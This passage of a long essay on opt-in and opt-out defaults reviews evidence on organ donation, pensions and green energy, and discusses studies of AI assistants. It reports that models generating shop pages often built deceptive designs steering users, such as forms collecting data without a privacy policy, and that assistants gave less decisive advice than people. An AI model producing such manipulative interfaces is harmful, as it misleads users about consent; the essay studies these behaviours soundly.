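Medicine offers a more direct comparison between a person's own claims and those of others, and here the models agreed with one another far more. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, gave eleven models 208 short cases about patients with rare diseases. GPT-4.1 wrote the cases from real disease data, and reviewers with medical or biomedical backgrounds removed or edited implausible ones. Each case ended with two defensible actions that served different values: the patient's autonomy, the patient's benefit, avoiding harm, or justice, which here meant the fair use of scarce resources. The models had to answer with a single letter. The researchers then calculated how often each value won:

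Win rate of a value = cases in which the model chose it ÷ cases in which it was one of the two options

Justice had the highest win rate in every model, from 57% in Qwen3-14B to 70% in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-20B. Within justice, the models mostly chose equal distribution over prioritizing the sickest patients or those with poor access to care. The study defines equality in terms of whether very expensive treatments are justifiable when they use up a disproportionate share of the budget. Preferring equality in this sense is close to preferring cost control, though the models still did not put the individual patient first.

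Autonomy did better against the patient's own welfare, and models consistently chose it when the two conflicted directly. If these priorities carried over to defaults, which is a large assumption, models would accept opt-out for organ donation, where a person's claim competes with fairness to patients on the waiting list. They would resist it for pensions, where the claim competes with that person's own good. This is the reverse of Thaler and Sunstein's position. The assumption may well fail, because the cases were about allocating scarce treatment, not obtaining organs.

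The models' choices also varied with who was making the decision in the case. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between the choice and the decision-maker's role was 0.504. The association between the choice and which model was answering was only 0.067, which was not statistically significant. For OpenAI's GPT models, the odds of choosing autonomy were 5.71 times as high when an individual decided as when a committee did. At that ratio, a model that chose autonomy in half of the committee cases would choose it in about 85% of the individual cases.

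Zhao and colleagues call this an authority bias, but their design can't show that the decision-maker's role caused the difference. They didn't vary the role while keeping the case the same. They identified it afterwards by searching the text for keywords, so committee cases may have differed from the others in many ways. Their "individual" group appears to include single doctors as well as patients. It is still worth testing whether assistants' policy advice depends on who asks. A ministry asking which donor law to adopt resembles a committee, while a citizen asking whether the state should presume consent resembles an individual, so an assistant might favour opt-out for the ministry and opt-in for the citizen when discussing the same bill.

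### What assistants build

An assistant that stresses autonomy when asked its opinion may not do so when it writes a form. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) had four models generate 1,080 parts of online shops, including sign-up forms, shopping carts and pages for cancelling a membership. Designers then checked the parts for deceptive designs, which steer users towards what benefits the company. They found at least one in 55.8% of the parts. The rate was 95.8% for membership sign-up and 81.9% for account creation.

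These totals combine many kinds of design, from urgent colours to missing information, so they don't show how often a box was already ticked. Some details do bear on consent. Over 66% of the membership forms and 51% of the account forms collected personal information without a privacy policy explaining its use. Many sign-in and sign-up windows also couldn't be closed, so shoppers had to register or leave. This makes those windows closer to a mandate than to either kind of default.

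The models produced deceptive designs partly because the instructions asked for close resemblance to real shops, which use them too. When Chen and colleagues added business goals such as maximising sales, the share of parts with a deceptive design rose from 52.5% to 68.3%. Asking for good usability instead lowered it only to 46.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second experiment, with two models and six types of part, the share fell from 54.2% to 38.9% when the prompt included a list of human values such as privacy, autonomy and informed consent, though the differences between prompts in that experiment were not statistically significant. Nearly all of the reduction came from Gemini 2.5 Pro rather than DeepSeek-V3.

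Chen and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which 20 people used ChatGPT to build shop pages, and every page had at least one deceptive design. Pre-ticked boxes were rare compared with fake discounts or testimonials. Chen and colleagues report that ChatGPT never warned its users, but Website Planet's *ChatGPT & Other LLMs Use Deceptive Web Design Patterns* reports one warning, about a pre-ticked newsletter box.

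A model can also set a default by leaving something out. *Many a Little Makes a Mickle* (2026) examined Android apps that models generated from 30 prompts, looking for code that collected, kept or shared more personal data than the app needed. The most common problem was with backups, where models often left out the privacy settings. If the code doesn't specify a setting, the phone's default applies, and the developer may never learn there was a choice. The paper attributes such omissions to common practices in the code that models learn from.

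Website owners face a similar problem with AI training data. A site can signal that AI companies should not train on its content, but many owners never decide whether to send that signal, and the company hosting the site may decide for them. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) found that such vendor defaults accounted for between 15% and 78% of the opt-outs it measured. The paper compares opting sites out by default and telling the owner, asking the owner during set-up, and doing neither. It calls the third option "no default", but sending no signal unless the owner acts is also a default. An assistant that builds a website has the same three options. Nobody seems to have counted which one assistants choose, or what they write into cookie banners.

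Different researchers studied different models, and none of them asked the same model both to advise on a default and to write the form, so the evidence doesn't establish that assistants recommend asking for consent but write forms that don't. There is some reason to expect a gap between what models favor and what they do. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026), seven models made consistent choices between pairs of outcomes, including government policies. The researchers then offered to fund an outcome if the model's essay, grant proposal, incident report or translation won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, although plain instructions to try hard had a large effect.

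That experiment measured the quality of the work, not its content, so a model's stated view of defaults could still appear in the forms it writes. Zhou and Ackerman also cite research in which models' preferences did match their advice about donations. An auditor could easily test this directly by asking a model whether a clinic should share records with researchers by default, then asking for the clinic's registration form in a separate conversation that doesn't mention records or defaults.

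### Where a leaning could come from

If such an audit did find a leaning, one possible source is writing on medical ethics and privacy law. Both fields treat permission as something a person gives, and European data protection law does not accept silence or a pre-ticked box as consent. A model trained on a lot of this writing might apply the same standard when it gives advice. This explanation predicts that assistants would recommend opt-in for organ donation, health records and AI training data. It predicts much less about pensions, where most of the writing is about whether people save enough. Vaccination appointments fall in between, because a clinic can book an appointment for someone and still ask for consent before the injection.

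Popular writing on nudges, by contrast, often presents opt-out as a cheap way to do good, with organ donation as a common example. *Nudging Consent and the New Opt Out System* (2024), an article about health data in England, states that donation in opt-out countries "increased exponentially to 99%". The 99% is the share of people whom the law counts as consenting, not the share who donate. A model trained on this writing would probably recommend opt-out for organs, pensions and vaccination appointments. It might also repeat the mistake, which would give an auditor a way to recognise the source. The prediction is less certain for organs because Thaler and Sunstein themselves oppose presumed consent, though simple endorsements of opt-out may well be more common in training text.

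Training for chat could matter more than either body of writing. Developers reward answers that seem helpful and harmless, and cautious answers may seem harmless more often than decisive ones. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared four inexpensive models with the top-rated human advice on 11,565 posts to a Reddit forum about relationships. The models recognised many of the same problems as the human commenters but were much less likely to tell anyone to act. On 153 posts where at least 70% of the substantial comments favoured leaving, often because of abuse or danger, the models recommended leaving about half as often as people did. Some of the gap reflects the forum's users, who reward bluntness. Van Nuenen names safety training as one plausible cause, along with the averaging of many sources and the general design of assistants.

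Caution could affect advice on defaults in several ways. If it means avoiding change, it will show up as status quo bias rather than a leaning towards either side. Cheung and colleagues found a stronger tendency towards inaction in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1, which suggests something of this kind. If caution instead means asking permission first, it will favour opt-in everywhere, including for pensions. Caution might also lead the assistant to avoid taking a side, either by recommending nothing or by suggesting that people be required to choose.

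| Field | Medical ethics and privacy law | Popular writing on nudges | Caution about change | Caution as asking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organ donation | Opt-in | Opt-out | Existing rule | Opt-in |
| Health records | Opt-in | Unclear | Existing rule | Opt-in |
| AI training data | Opt-in | Unclear | Existing rule | Opt-in |
| Pensions | Unclear | Opt-out | Existing rule | Opt-in |
| Vaccination appointments | Weakly opt-in | Opt-out | Existing rule | Opt-in |

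These predictions are conjectures, and several of the causes could operate at once. Pensions are a better test of the explanations than organ donation, the usual example in debates about defaults, because opt-in advice on organ donation would fit three of the four columns. An assistant that recommended opt-in for health records and opt-out for pensions, whatever the existing rule, would probably be following what people have written about each field. One that recommended opt-in for both would have a more general preference for opt-in. The results from generated shops suggest another source, the commercial web, which would favour whichever default signs up more customers. Its influence should appear mainly in forms and code, and less in advice to a ministry.

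An overall average can hide leanings that differ between fields. If an assistant consistently recommended opt-in for 25 of 30 policies on bodies and data, and opt-out for 25 of 30 on money and energy, the total would be 30 of each. An auditor who reported only the total would miss the strong leaning in each group. Auditors should therefore report results by field, with enough policies in each to tell a leaning from chance.

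Two further comparisons could help identify the cause. An auditor could put the same questions to a model before and after its training for chat, as Cheung and colleagues did for moral dilemmas. A leaning present before that training would suggest that the text was the cause. The auditor could also invent a field that nobody has written about, such as a scheme that borrows idle home computers to forecast floods unless their owners object. A model that still recommended opt-in, whichever rule was already in place, would be applying a general preference rather than imitating a literature, though it could have picked up that preference from the text or from later training.

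## What opt-out achieves in organ donation

The mistaken belief that 99% of people donate under opt-out probably comes from comparisons of national consent rates. *Defaults and Donation Decisions* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2004) compared the share of people whom the law treated as willing donors in eleven European countries. The share ranged from 4% in Denmark to 28% in the Netherlands under opt-in, and from 86% in Sweden to more than 99.9% in Austria under opt-out.

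The consent rate under opt-out is the share of people who have not objected. It includes people who have never heard of the law, and most of the people it includes will die in circumstances that make donation impossible. Johnson and Goldstein also looked at actual donors between 1991 and 2001, adjusting for religion, education and transplant facilities. They estimated 16.4 deceased donors per million people a year under opt-out and 14.1 under opt-in, a difference of 16%. By comparison, Austria's consent rate was eight times Germany's.

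### Where the effect weakens

Several things have to go right before a donation happens. A person has to die in a way that leaves the organs usable, which happens in about 1.5% of deaths in the United States, according to Kessler and Roth (2025), in *Increasing Organ Donor Registration as a Means to Increase Transplantation*. Hospital staff have to recognise the patient as a possible donor, the family usually has to agree, and surgeons have to recover the organs. Roughly:

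Donors = deaths with usable organs × share identified × share with consent × share recovered

A default acts directly only on consent, which itself depends on two things:

Share with consent = sum, over all register categories, of (share of potential donors in that category × share of them for whom donation is agreed)

Opt-out treats people who never registered as having given "deemed consent". If their families agree to donation less often than the families of people who signed up, much of the apparent gain in consent won't lead to donations. Pension defaults don't have this problem, because no relative has to confirm them.

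Opt-out has its largest effect on registration. In Johnson and Goldstein's online experiment, 42% of participants agreed to be donors under opt-in, 82% under opt-out and 79% when they had to choose. The 79% figure suggests that most people are willing to donate, and that a legislature could get nearly all the benefit of opt-out by requiring an answer.

Kessler and Roth tested that idea by letting 1,043 Massachusetts residents change their actual status on the state's donor register. Each person was given either a box to tick or a compulsory yes-or-no question. Among those who came to the laboratory, 60% ended up registered under each version. The experiment could have missed a difference of a few points, but not the 37-point gap found when the choice was hypothetical. Driving licence offices in California, New York and Hawaii had also switched between the two kinds of question, with an overall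 effect close to zero.

American law requires people to explicitly agree before they can join a donor register, so Kessler and Roth could not test opt-out. Their results mainly cast doubt on required choice, and on asking people what they would do in an imaginary state. Required choice is also hard to enforce. Johnson and Goldstein report that when Virginia tried it, over 24% of people refused to state a preference. Asking again worked better in Massachusetts, where 27% of the participants who arrived unregistered joined, although all had passed up an earlier chance. Fewer than 1% of registered donors left.

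People who sign up are more likely to become donors. In New England between 2010 and 2012, organ recovery rates were 32 to 44 percentage points higher for medically suitable people who had registered than for those who hadn't. Some of that gap may come from families who would have agreed anyway. Registering people by default may also not produce the same gain because, as Steffel and colleagues point out, relatives are less sure of the dead person's wishes under opt-out.

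Relatives may be more willing to donate when someone stayed silent under opt-in than when they explicitly refused. Kessler and Roth asked 803 people what a family should do when the dead person was not a registered donor. If that person had left a box unticked, 38% said the family should donate, compared with 27% if the person had answered "no". A compulsory question therefore makes refusals clearer as well as consent. How staff approach the family can matter just as much. In a study of cornea donation that Steffel and colleagues describe, 82% of families agreed when staff asked in person and 55% when they telephoned.

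### Why comparisons of countries favour opt-out

Steffel and colleagues found 14 studies that compared places with different consent laws, and estimated that donations were roughly 30% higher on average under opt-out. Eleven studies found higher rates under opt-out. The other three found no reliable difference, but two of them used no statistical controls and wrongly counted the United Kingdom as an opt-out country. Some of the studies that favoured opt-out are also weak. One compared a single hospital in Austria with one in the United States.

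Even good studies that compare countries have trouble separating the effect of an opt-out law from the effects of other differences between the countries. Felder and Abbasi (2025), in *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?*, studied 26 countries. All five common law countries had opt-in systems. Catholics were a majority in 10 of the 16 opt-out countries but only 2 of the 10 opt-in countries, and Catholic countries tend to have more deceased donors. After adjusting for religion and health spending, they still estimated about seven more kidney transplants from deceased donors per million people under opt-out. Other differences between the countries could account for some or all of this increase.

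Hospital capacity may also affect donation rates. In one analysis that Steffel and colleagues review, the number of transplant centres per person predicted donation better than the consent law did. In another, health spending mattered far more than the law. Spain has opt-out and one of the most widely copied donation systems in the world. Some researchers credit its success to the law combined with better hospital organisation.

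Comparing one country before and after a change of law avoids part of this problem, because its religion and legal tradition stay much the same. The early studies of this kind reported huge effects, including a 565% rise in kidney donations in Singapore after 1987 and a doubling in Belgium. Most had few donors and no comparison group, so their estimates included the effects of everything else that changed at the same time. In Chile, by contrast, deceased donation fell by 29% in the two years after the country's 2010 law, and families refused more often.

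### What happened in countries that switched

Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, combined the two approaches. They compared six countries that moved from opt-in to opt-out between 2000 and 2023 with 18 that kept opt-in throughout:

Effect of the law = change in donors where the law changed − change over the same years where it didn't

This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of anything that influences both groups equally. It assumes that, after adjusting for national income and road deaths, donation would have followed parallel paths in the two groups if no law had changed.

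On average, opt-out added 1.21 deceased donors per million people a year, or 7%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from a fall of 0.70 to a rise of 3.12, so the increase could be due to chance. The number of living donors, who give a kidney or part of their liver, fell by 4.59 per million, or 29%, with an interval from 8.63 to 0.55 fewer. The total number of donors fell by 3.38 per million, which could also be due to chance.

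| Country | Year of switch | Deceased donors per million | Living donors per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 2005 | −0.67 | −3.83 |
| Argentina | 2005 | +5.22* | −4.90 |
| Wales | 2015 | +4.92* | −3.64 |
| England | 2020 | −3.25* | −7.41* |
| Netherlands | 2020 | +1.61 | −2.20* |
| Scotland | 2021 | −0.56 | −5.55* |

(An asterisk marks effects that are statistically significant at the 5% level.)

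If the averages are right, the change leaves kidney patients worse off. A deceased donor provides about 1.5 to 1.8 usable kidneys, so 1.21 extra donors would supply about two kidneys, while the lost living donors would have supplied up to 4.59. Kidneys from living donors also tend to do better. The University of Nottingham's *Opt-out organ donation policies are reducing the amount of living donors* (2025) gives a ten-year survival rate of 90% after a transplant from a living donor and 75% after one from a deceased donor.

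But the averages depend heavily on which countries and years are included. An earlier version of the paper, *Negative Spillover Effects of Opt-out Defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2024), reported a statistically significant rise of 2.79 deceased donors per million and a fall of 3.56 living donors. It covered seven countries that had switched to opt-out, with data ending in 2019 to avoid the pandemic. The published version runs to 2023 and includes England, the Netherlands and Scotland, which switched in 2020 or 2021, so at most three of its six countries were among the original seven.

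The change of countries probably explains most of the change in the result for deceased donors. The published averages are simple means of the six countries, so anyone can recalculate them for part of the group. Slovakia, Argentina and Wales average a rise of 3.2 deceased donors per million, close to the figure in the earlier version. England, the Netherlands and Scotland average a fall of 0.7. The change of countries also explains why the earlier version put the fall in living donors at 62% even though it was smaller in absolute terms, since the countries in that sample had far fewer living donors to begin with.

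### Whether opt-out discourages living donors

The evidence for a fall in living donors has the same weakness. The fall is statistically significant only in the three countries that switched to opt-out during the pandemic, when hospitals cut back transplants. The comparison countries went through the pandemic too, so the pandemic can explain the result only if it reduced living donation more in Britain and the Netherlands than elsewhere. Güntürkün and colleagues repeated the analysis without the years from 2020 on and report effects in the same direction.

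Stefan Felder, the economist who wrote the 26-country study with Abbasi, disputes the finding in a comment summarised in the University of Basel's *Does the opt-out system lead to crowding-out of living organ donations?* Felder argues that Turkey and Cyprus distort the comparison group because living donation fluctuates wildly there. Güntürkün and colleagues also allowed for effects up to three years before each law came into force. Felder finds that without this allowance, the fall in living donors disappears and the rise in deceased donors becomes statistically significant. Because the finding is so sensitive to one assumption, it cannot firmly establish whether opt-out reduces living donation.

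There is some experimental evidence for how such a fall could happen. Güntürkün and colleagues suspected that people believe opt-out has solved the organ shortage. They surveyed 435 people in Germany, which does not have opt-out, and Austria, which does. The Austrians were more inclined to think there were already enough organs. They were as willing as the Germans to give a kidney or part of their liver to close family, but less willing to give to a friend, a distant relative or a stranger, by 0.3 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale.

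Germans and Austrians might differ for other reasons, so the researchers also asked 1,721 people to imagine a country with a randomly assigned default and registration rate. Opt-out lowered willingness to donate to people outside the close family by about 0.2 points. The drop was clear when 85% of the imagined population was registered, but not when 15% was. In another experiment, with 1,582 Germans, mentioning organ shortages made people more willing to donate to strangers.

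The last experiment took place in Switzerland, where voters had approved opt-out in 2022 but the law had not yet taken effect. Some of the 1,225 participants read a realistic description, which explained that opt-out would not end the shortage. They were less likely than the others to think that supply would be sufficient, but about as willing to donate. The paper's evidence that honest publicity would bring back living donors is only suggestive, because it comes from a statistical model of an indirect effect through beliefs about supply.

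The proposed cause also looks too small to explain the fall. Güntürkün and colleagues cite figures showing that altruistic donations made up 10% of living kidney donations in the United Kingdom in 2019–20. Unless those figures leave out many gifts between friends, losing every altruistic donor would account for only about a third of a 29% fall, and the experiments found no reliable drop in willingness to help close family.

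Felder and Abbasi offer an explanation that does involve relatives. In their model, someone will give a kidney to a relative if

α*u* − *l* ≥ *p*α*u*

Here *u* is what the patient gains from a kidney, α is how much the relative cares about that gain, *l* is what the relative loses by donating, and *p* is the chance that the patient will get a deceased donor's kidney instead. If α*u* is 8 and *l* is 4, the relative donates if *p* is at most 0.5. When more organs come from deceased donors, *p* rises and some relatives no longer need to donate. Felder and Abbasi attribute about half of the gap in living donation between opt-in and opt-out countries to this effect.

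If that account is right, part of the fall in living donation would be a benefit, because it would spare healthy people from surgery. But the account can't explain what happened in England, where the numbers of deceased and living donors both fell. Disruption to hospitals fits that pattern better.

### Britain and the Netherlands since their reforms

Wales, which switched to opt-out in December 2015, offers the best British evidence for it. Steffel and colleagues report that registrations rose by 11% and the share of potential donors who became donors rose by 3%, while families refused as often as before. That comparison covered only a short period, but the later estimate of nearly five extra deceased donors per million also suggests an increase.

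According to *Improvidence, Precaution, and the Logical-Empirical Disconnect in UK Health Policy*, 80% of people in England said they were willing to donate before the switch to opt-out, but only 37% had recorded a decision. *Trends in organ donation in England, Scotland and Wales* cites a forecast that the switch could save 700 lives a year.

National figures do not so far show that opt-out increases donation. In *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation*, Jansen, Wind and colleagues (2026) used the records of the English and Dutch transplant services. England had 1,432 deceased donors in 2019, 1,043 in 2020 and 1,207 in 2025. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of families who agreed to donation when staff approached them fell from 69% to 57%. In recent years, more than half of families have refused when consent was only deemed.

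*What Does the Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019* (McLaughlin and Mays, 2024) explains that, under the new law, relatives in England are supposed to support the dead person's decision and no longer make it themselves. The official evaluation found that many relatives still saw the decision as theirs. It also concluded that the law was unlikely to have caused the fall in family consent. Jansen and colleagues point to public opinion of the National Health Service, which worsened over the same years. That is plausible, but many things changed in England after 2020, so the timing is weak evidence for any single cause.

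The Netherlands did more than change the default. It asked every adult to register a choice, and recorded those who didn't reply as having "no objection". The effect shows in the register entries of potential donors who died in intensive care:

| Entry in the Dutch register | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 21% | 28% |
| No objection | – | 20% |
| No | 20% | 39% |
| Relatives decide | 7% | 7% |
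| Not registered | 52% | 6% |

The reform produced more refusals than new volunteers. Families also declined in more than half of the "no objection" cases, so that group yielded fewer than 10 consents for every 100 potential donors. Some families of unregistered people had agreed under the old law too. Overall, consent rose only from about 34% of potential donors in 2017–2019 to 36% in 2022–2025, which could be chance. (The paper's own comparison has the two Dutch rows the wrong way round.)

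Other Dutch figures look better. The share of families who agreed when approached rose from 42% in 2019 to 56% in 2025, but staff no longer approached many families of people who had registered a "no". Deceased donors reached a record 360 in 2024. Jansen and colleagues attribute part of the increase to more donations after euthanasia and to better ways of preserving organs. They still consider the law valuable because it led to investment and prompted families to discuss donation. They also think both governments should have promoted donation more openly.

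Scotland switched to opt-out in March 2021 and Northern Ireland in 2023, and Switzerland planned to do so in 2026. The Canadian province of Nova Scotia switched during the pandemic. Sarti, Sutherland and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 relatives there for *Nova Scotia's Deemed Consent for Deceased Organ Donation* and found that their awareness of the law varied. Brazil adopted opt-out in 1997 but repealed it a year later, after many people came to fear that doctors would put collecting organs before saving lives. Brazilians recorded objections when they got a driving licence, which many poor people didn't have.

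### What an adviser can tell the official

An assistant can tell the German official with high confidence that opt-out would greatly increase the number of people the law counts as donors. It can say with moderate confidence that opt-out countries have more deceased donors than otherwise similar opt-in countries. It should not present that difference as what Germany would gain by changing its law.

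In Germany, which has about 84 million people, the average effect in the published study would mean about 100 more deceased donors a year, but the interval runs from about 60 fewer to about 260 more. Even this range assumes that Germany would resemble the six very different countries in the study.

Opponents of the bill cannot fairly say that opt-out has been shown to fail, given the results in Wales and Argentina. An assistant can reasonably warn about living donors if it adds that the finding is disputed. The case for replacing opt-in with required choice is weak if the aim is more registrations, because the large gain in the hypothetical experiment disappeared when the registrations were real. Asking people more often looks more promising, though the main evidence comes from one American state.

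The most widely supported advice, under opt-in or opt-out laws, is to pay for trained staff to identify donors and speak with families. In Britain, a working group of officials and transplant specialists advised staff not to begin conversations with grieving relatives by mentioning the opt-out law, in case it provoked resistance. The official should therefore ask what the Bundestag bill would have doctors do when a dead person never registered and the family refuses donation.

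## What defaults achieve in saving, energy and other fields

A pension default, like an organ donation default, affects enrolment much more than the final outcome. Most of the effect on saving disappears within a few years, largely because people change jobs.

### What an average effect tells an adviser

An adviser who wants a single number will probably use the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues. In its 38 datasets with yes-or-no choices, the share of people choosing an option was on average 27 percentage points higher under opt-out than under opt-in.

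The 58 results behind this average differ widely. Of these, 46 showed a clear increase, ten no clear effect and two a clear decrease. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) stresses these null and negative results. Chance differences between samples explain only about 2% of the variation. If the studies are weighted about equally, the published margin of error implies that true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.58 around the average of 0.68. About 95% of them would then lie between −0.5 and 1.8. For a programme that 20% of people join under opt-in, the average effect would raise participation to about 52%, but effects within that range could put it anywhere from about 5% to 96%. The low end is doubtful because the calculation assumes a symmetrical spread, and clear decreases were rare.

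Knowing the field helps only a little in predicting how large a default's effect will be. Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and probably smaller ones on environmental choices. But after Jachimowicz and colleagues accounted for the field, the country, the type of experiment and several other features, chance still could not explain over 90% of the remaining variation in effects.

The average could also be too high if researchers tend to publish only successful experiments. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for this publication bias and found that, if anything, large effects were missing, though they warn that such tests are unreliable when results vary so much. The question also arose later in a dispute about nudges in general. Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled 447 effects of nudges, including reminders and labels as well as defaults, and reported an average of 0.43 standard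 deviations. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data, combining models that estimate how often unwelcome results go unpublished with models that test whether less precise studies report larger effects.

| Type of nudge | Unadjusted average | Adjusted average | Adjusted, most precise estimate from each study |
|---|---|---|---|
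| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Structure, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The title of the reply is too strong when applied to defaults. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, the adjusted interval ran from 0 to 0.43, and the data fitted an average effect about as well as no average effect. When the analysis used only the most precise estimate from each study, the data favoured an effect by about three to one. A second reply, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022), made an exception for defaults. Its evidence for the exception was the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so the reply adds no independent support.

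Critics of both replies objected to averaging such different things at all. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, did so soon after the replies appeared, and Maier and colleagues answered in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) gives an example from the data. One study recorded an effect of 3.08 standard deviations for serving larger portions in a cafeteria. Many customers ate everything on their plates, which left little variation in the amounts eaten and inflated the standardised effect. Measured by calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80.

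Replication Index also points out that the adjusted models assume a symmetrical spread of true effects. With an average near zero, such a spread implies that many nudges are harmful, although 91% of the estimates were positive. The missing negative results may be unpublished, or most nudges may do little while a few do a lot. The data fit both explanations. Replication Index therefore prefers to average only the positive effects, which gives 0.26 or 0.44 depending on the model. But the positive half of any spread centred on zero has a positive average, and an official choosing a policy doesn't know in advance whether its effect will be positive.

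In the same reanalysis, Maier and colleagues estimated an adjusted effect of 0.00 for nudges in finance, with strong evidence against any average effect. An adviser who used this average to forecast the effect of automatic pension enrolment would be badly wrong, because payroll records show that automatic enrolment raises participation a great deal. The averages support only the claim that defaults usually move choices towards the default, and probably more than most other nudges do. To estimate the size of the effect, an adviser needs studies of the same kind of default, preferably ones that followed people after they enrolled.

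### From enrolment to retirement savings

Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a large American company that began automatically enrolling new staff in its pension plan. Participation was 86% among staff hired under the new rule, compared with 49% among those hired shortly before it. This result did much to make opt-out pensions popular.

Part of the gap closes over time, because many people who have to sign up eventually do. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows that participation among workers hired before automatic enrolment rose from about 25% after one month to 55% after two and 80% after 20. For these workers, the default mostly affected when they started saving.

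Wealth in retirement also depends on how much people contribute, whether they keep their employer's contributions, and whether they spend the money early. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) were the first to combine these factors, in *Smaller than We Thought?*. They used records from nine American companies that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. At each company, they compared people hired in the year before the change with those hired in the year after, about 118,000 people across the nine companies.

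To compare workers who stayed for different lengths of time, the researchers calculated what each would have saved if investments had always earned 5% a year:

*b*ₜ = 1.05^(1/12) × *b*ₜ₋₁ + *c*ₜ(1 + *mv*) / 12

Here *b*ₜ is the balance after month *t*, as a share of annual salary, and *c*ₜ is the share of salary the worker contributes. The employer adds a proportion *m* of that contribution, and the worker gets to keep a proportion *v* of the employer's money. The researchers subtracted withdrawals and then calculated the constant contribution rate that would have produced the same final balance. The policy's effect on saving is the rise in that rate.

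At the four companies that introduced automatic enrolment alone, the estimate shrank each time the researchers added something that earlier studies had left out:

| What the estimate takes into account | Extra saving, as a share of pay | Extra saving per year on a salary of $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions in the first year, assumed to continue | 2.20% | $880 |
| Contributions over five years | 1.84% | $736 |
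| Employer money lost by leaving early | 1.48% | $592 |
| Withdrawals | 0.62% | $248 |

The first fall came about because, after their first year, workers who had to sign up tended to raise their contributions faster and so partly caught up. A low default can also hold back people who would have chosen to save more. At the company with the highest default contribution rate, 5% of pay, the gap in average contributions shrank from 2.3% of pay to 0.6% within a year. Automatically enrolled staff were still more likely to be in the plan.

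The second fall came from rules about which departing workers keep their employer's contributions. At two of the four companies, workers who left within three years lost all of that money. At each of the four, more than half of the workers hired under the new rule left within five years.

Withdrawals reduced the effect the most. Across the nine companies, people cashed out an average of 42% of their balance when they left. If everyone had cashed out that share, the effect would have fallen from 1.48% to about 0.86% of pay. It fell further because automatically enrolled staff more often left with small balances, which people are more likely to cash out. Employers could also close accounts worth less than $1,000 without asking the worker.

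The remaining gain of 0.62% of pay still means that workers save about a fifth more than comparable workers did under opt-in. That is worthwhile for a cheap policy, but an adviser who quotes only the jump from 49% to 86% will lead an employer to greatly overestimate it.

Raising contributions automatically each year added less than its supporters had expected. Earlier work found that about 85% of workers accepted such increases when they were the default. In a larger group of 21 plans, Choi and colleagues found that 43% accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Many of those who accepted would have raised their contributions anyway. At the two companies that added automatic increases to existing automatic enrolment, the full estimated effect was 0.23% of pay. The estimate rises to 0.87% if workers accept increases as often as they do in plans run by Vanguard, a large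 investment company.

Nine companies are a small sample, and the workers were mostly young. The last step in the table also depends on American rules that let people spend their pension savings when they change jobs. Choi and colleagues note that many other countries don't allow withdrawals until retirement. In those countries, 1.48% may be a better guide than 0.62%, though this is an inference from American behaviour. The difference also suggests that a finance ministry could gain more by restricting early withdrawals than by choosing a better default.

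### Whether people borrow what they save

Extra pension savings leave a household no richer if it borrows the same amount elsewhere. Britain was an unusually good place to test whether automatic enrolment leads to such borrowing, because the government phased it in and gave small employers effectively random starting dates, based on the last two digits of a tax number. Beshears, Blakstad and colleagues (2024), in *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt?*, linked pension records to credit files for workers at firms with 2 to 29 employees. About 14% of the workers opted out.

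For those who stayed in, each additional month of enrolment added £33 to £39 to pension savings and £7 to unsecured debt, such as overdrafts and personal loans. Borrowing offset about a fifth of the gain. The extra debt doesn't seem to have caused financial difficulty. After 41 months, enrolment had lowered the share of people who had defaulted on a loan in the previous six years by 1.6 percentage points and slightly raised credit scores.

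Mortgage balances rose by about £120 a month, far more than pension savings did. The share of people with a mortgage rose by 1.9 percentage points over the 41 months, and people who take out a mortgage usually gain a house along with the debt. Whether these households ended up richer depends on what they bought and what it is now worth, which credit files don't show.

The British policy also did more than change the default. Employers had to contribute for anyone who stayed in, and their money made up about half of the extra savings. Workers who borrowed a little to keep that contribution may have made a sensible choice. Choukhmane and Palmer (2023) found that when the government later raised the minimum contribution, customers of one bank increased their credit card balances by 79p for every £1 lost from take-home pay. The results for the low initial rate may therefore not hold at higher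 rates.

An American study found less evidence of borrowing. *Borrowing to Save?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2022) examined the US Army's automatic enrolment of new civilian staff, and estimated that after four years it had added 4.1% of one year's salary to their contributions. The study found no significant change in debt, excluding car loans and first mortgages. But its sample was much smaller than the British one, and it couldn't rule out an increase of up to 28% of the extra contributions. The British figure falls within that range, so the two studies don't conflict.

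### Green tariffs and peak prices

Energy defaults can produce very high enrolment. When one German supplier made green electricity its standard contract, 94% of customers kept it and only 4.3% moved to a cheaper one. At the time, fewer than 1% of German households had chosen green electricity themselves.

That comparison had no control group, but a later experiment did. In *Domestic uptake of green energy promoted by opt-out tariffs*, Ebeling and Lotz (2015) randomly varied whether a German supplier's website preselected the green option for 41,952 households. About 7% of the contracts people bought were green under opt-in, compared with about 69% under opt-out. This 62-point gap is more than twice the average in the meta-analysis, even though environmental defaults tended to have weaker effects there. So an energy regulator shouldn't rely on the average for the field either.

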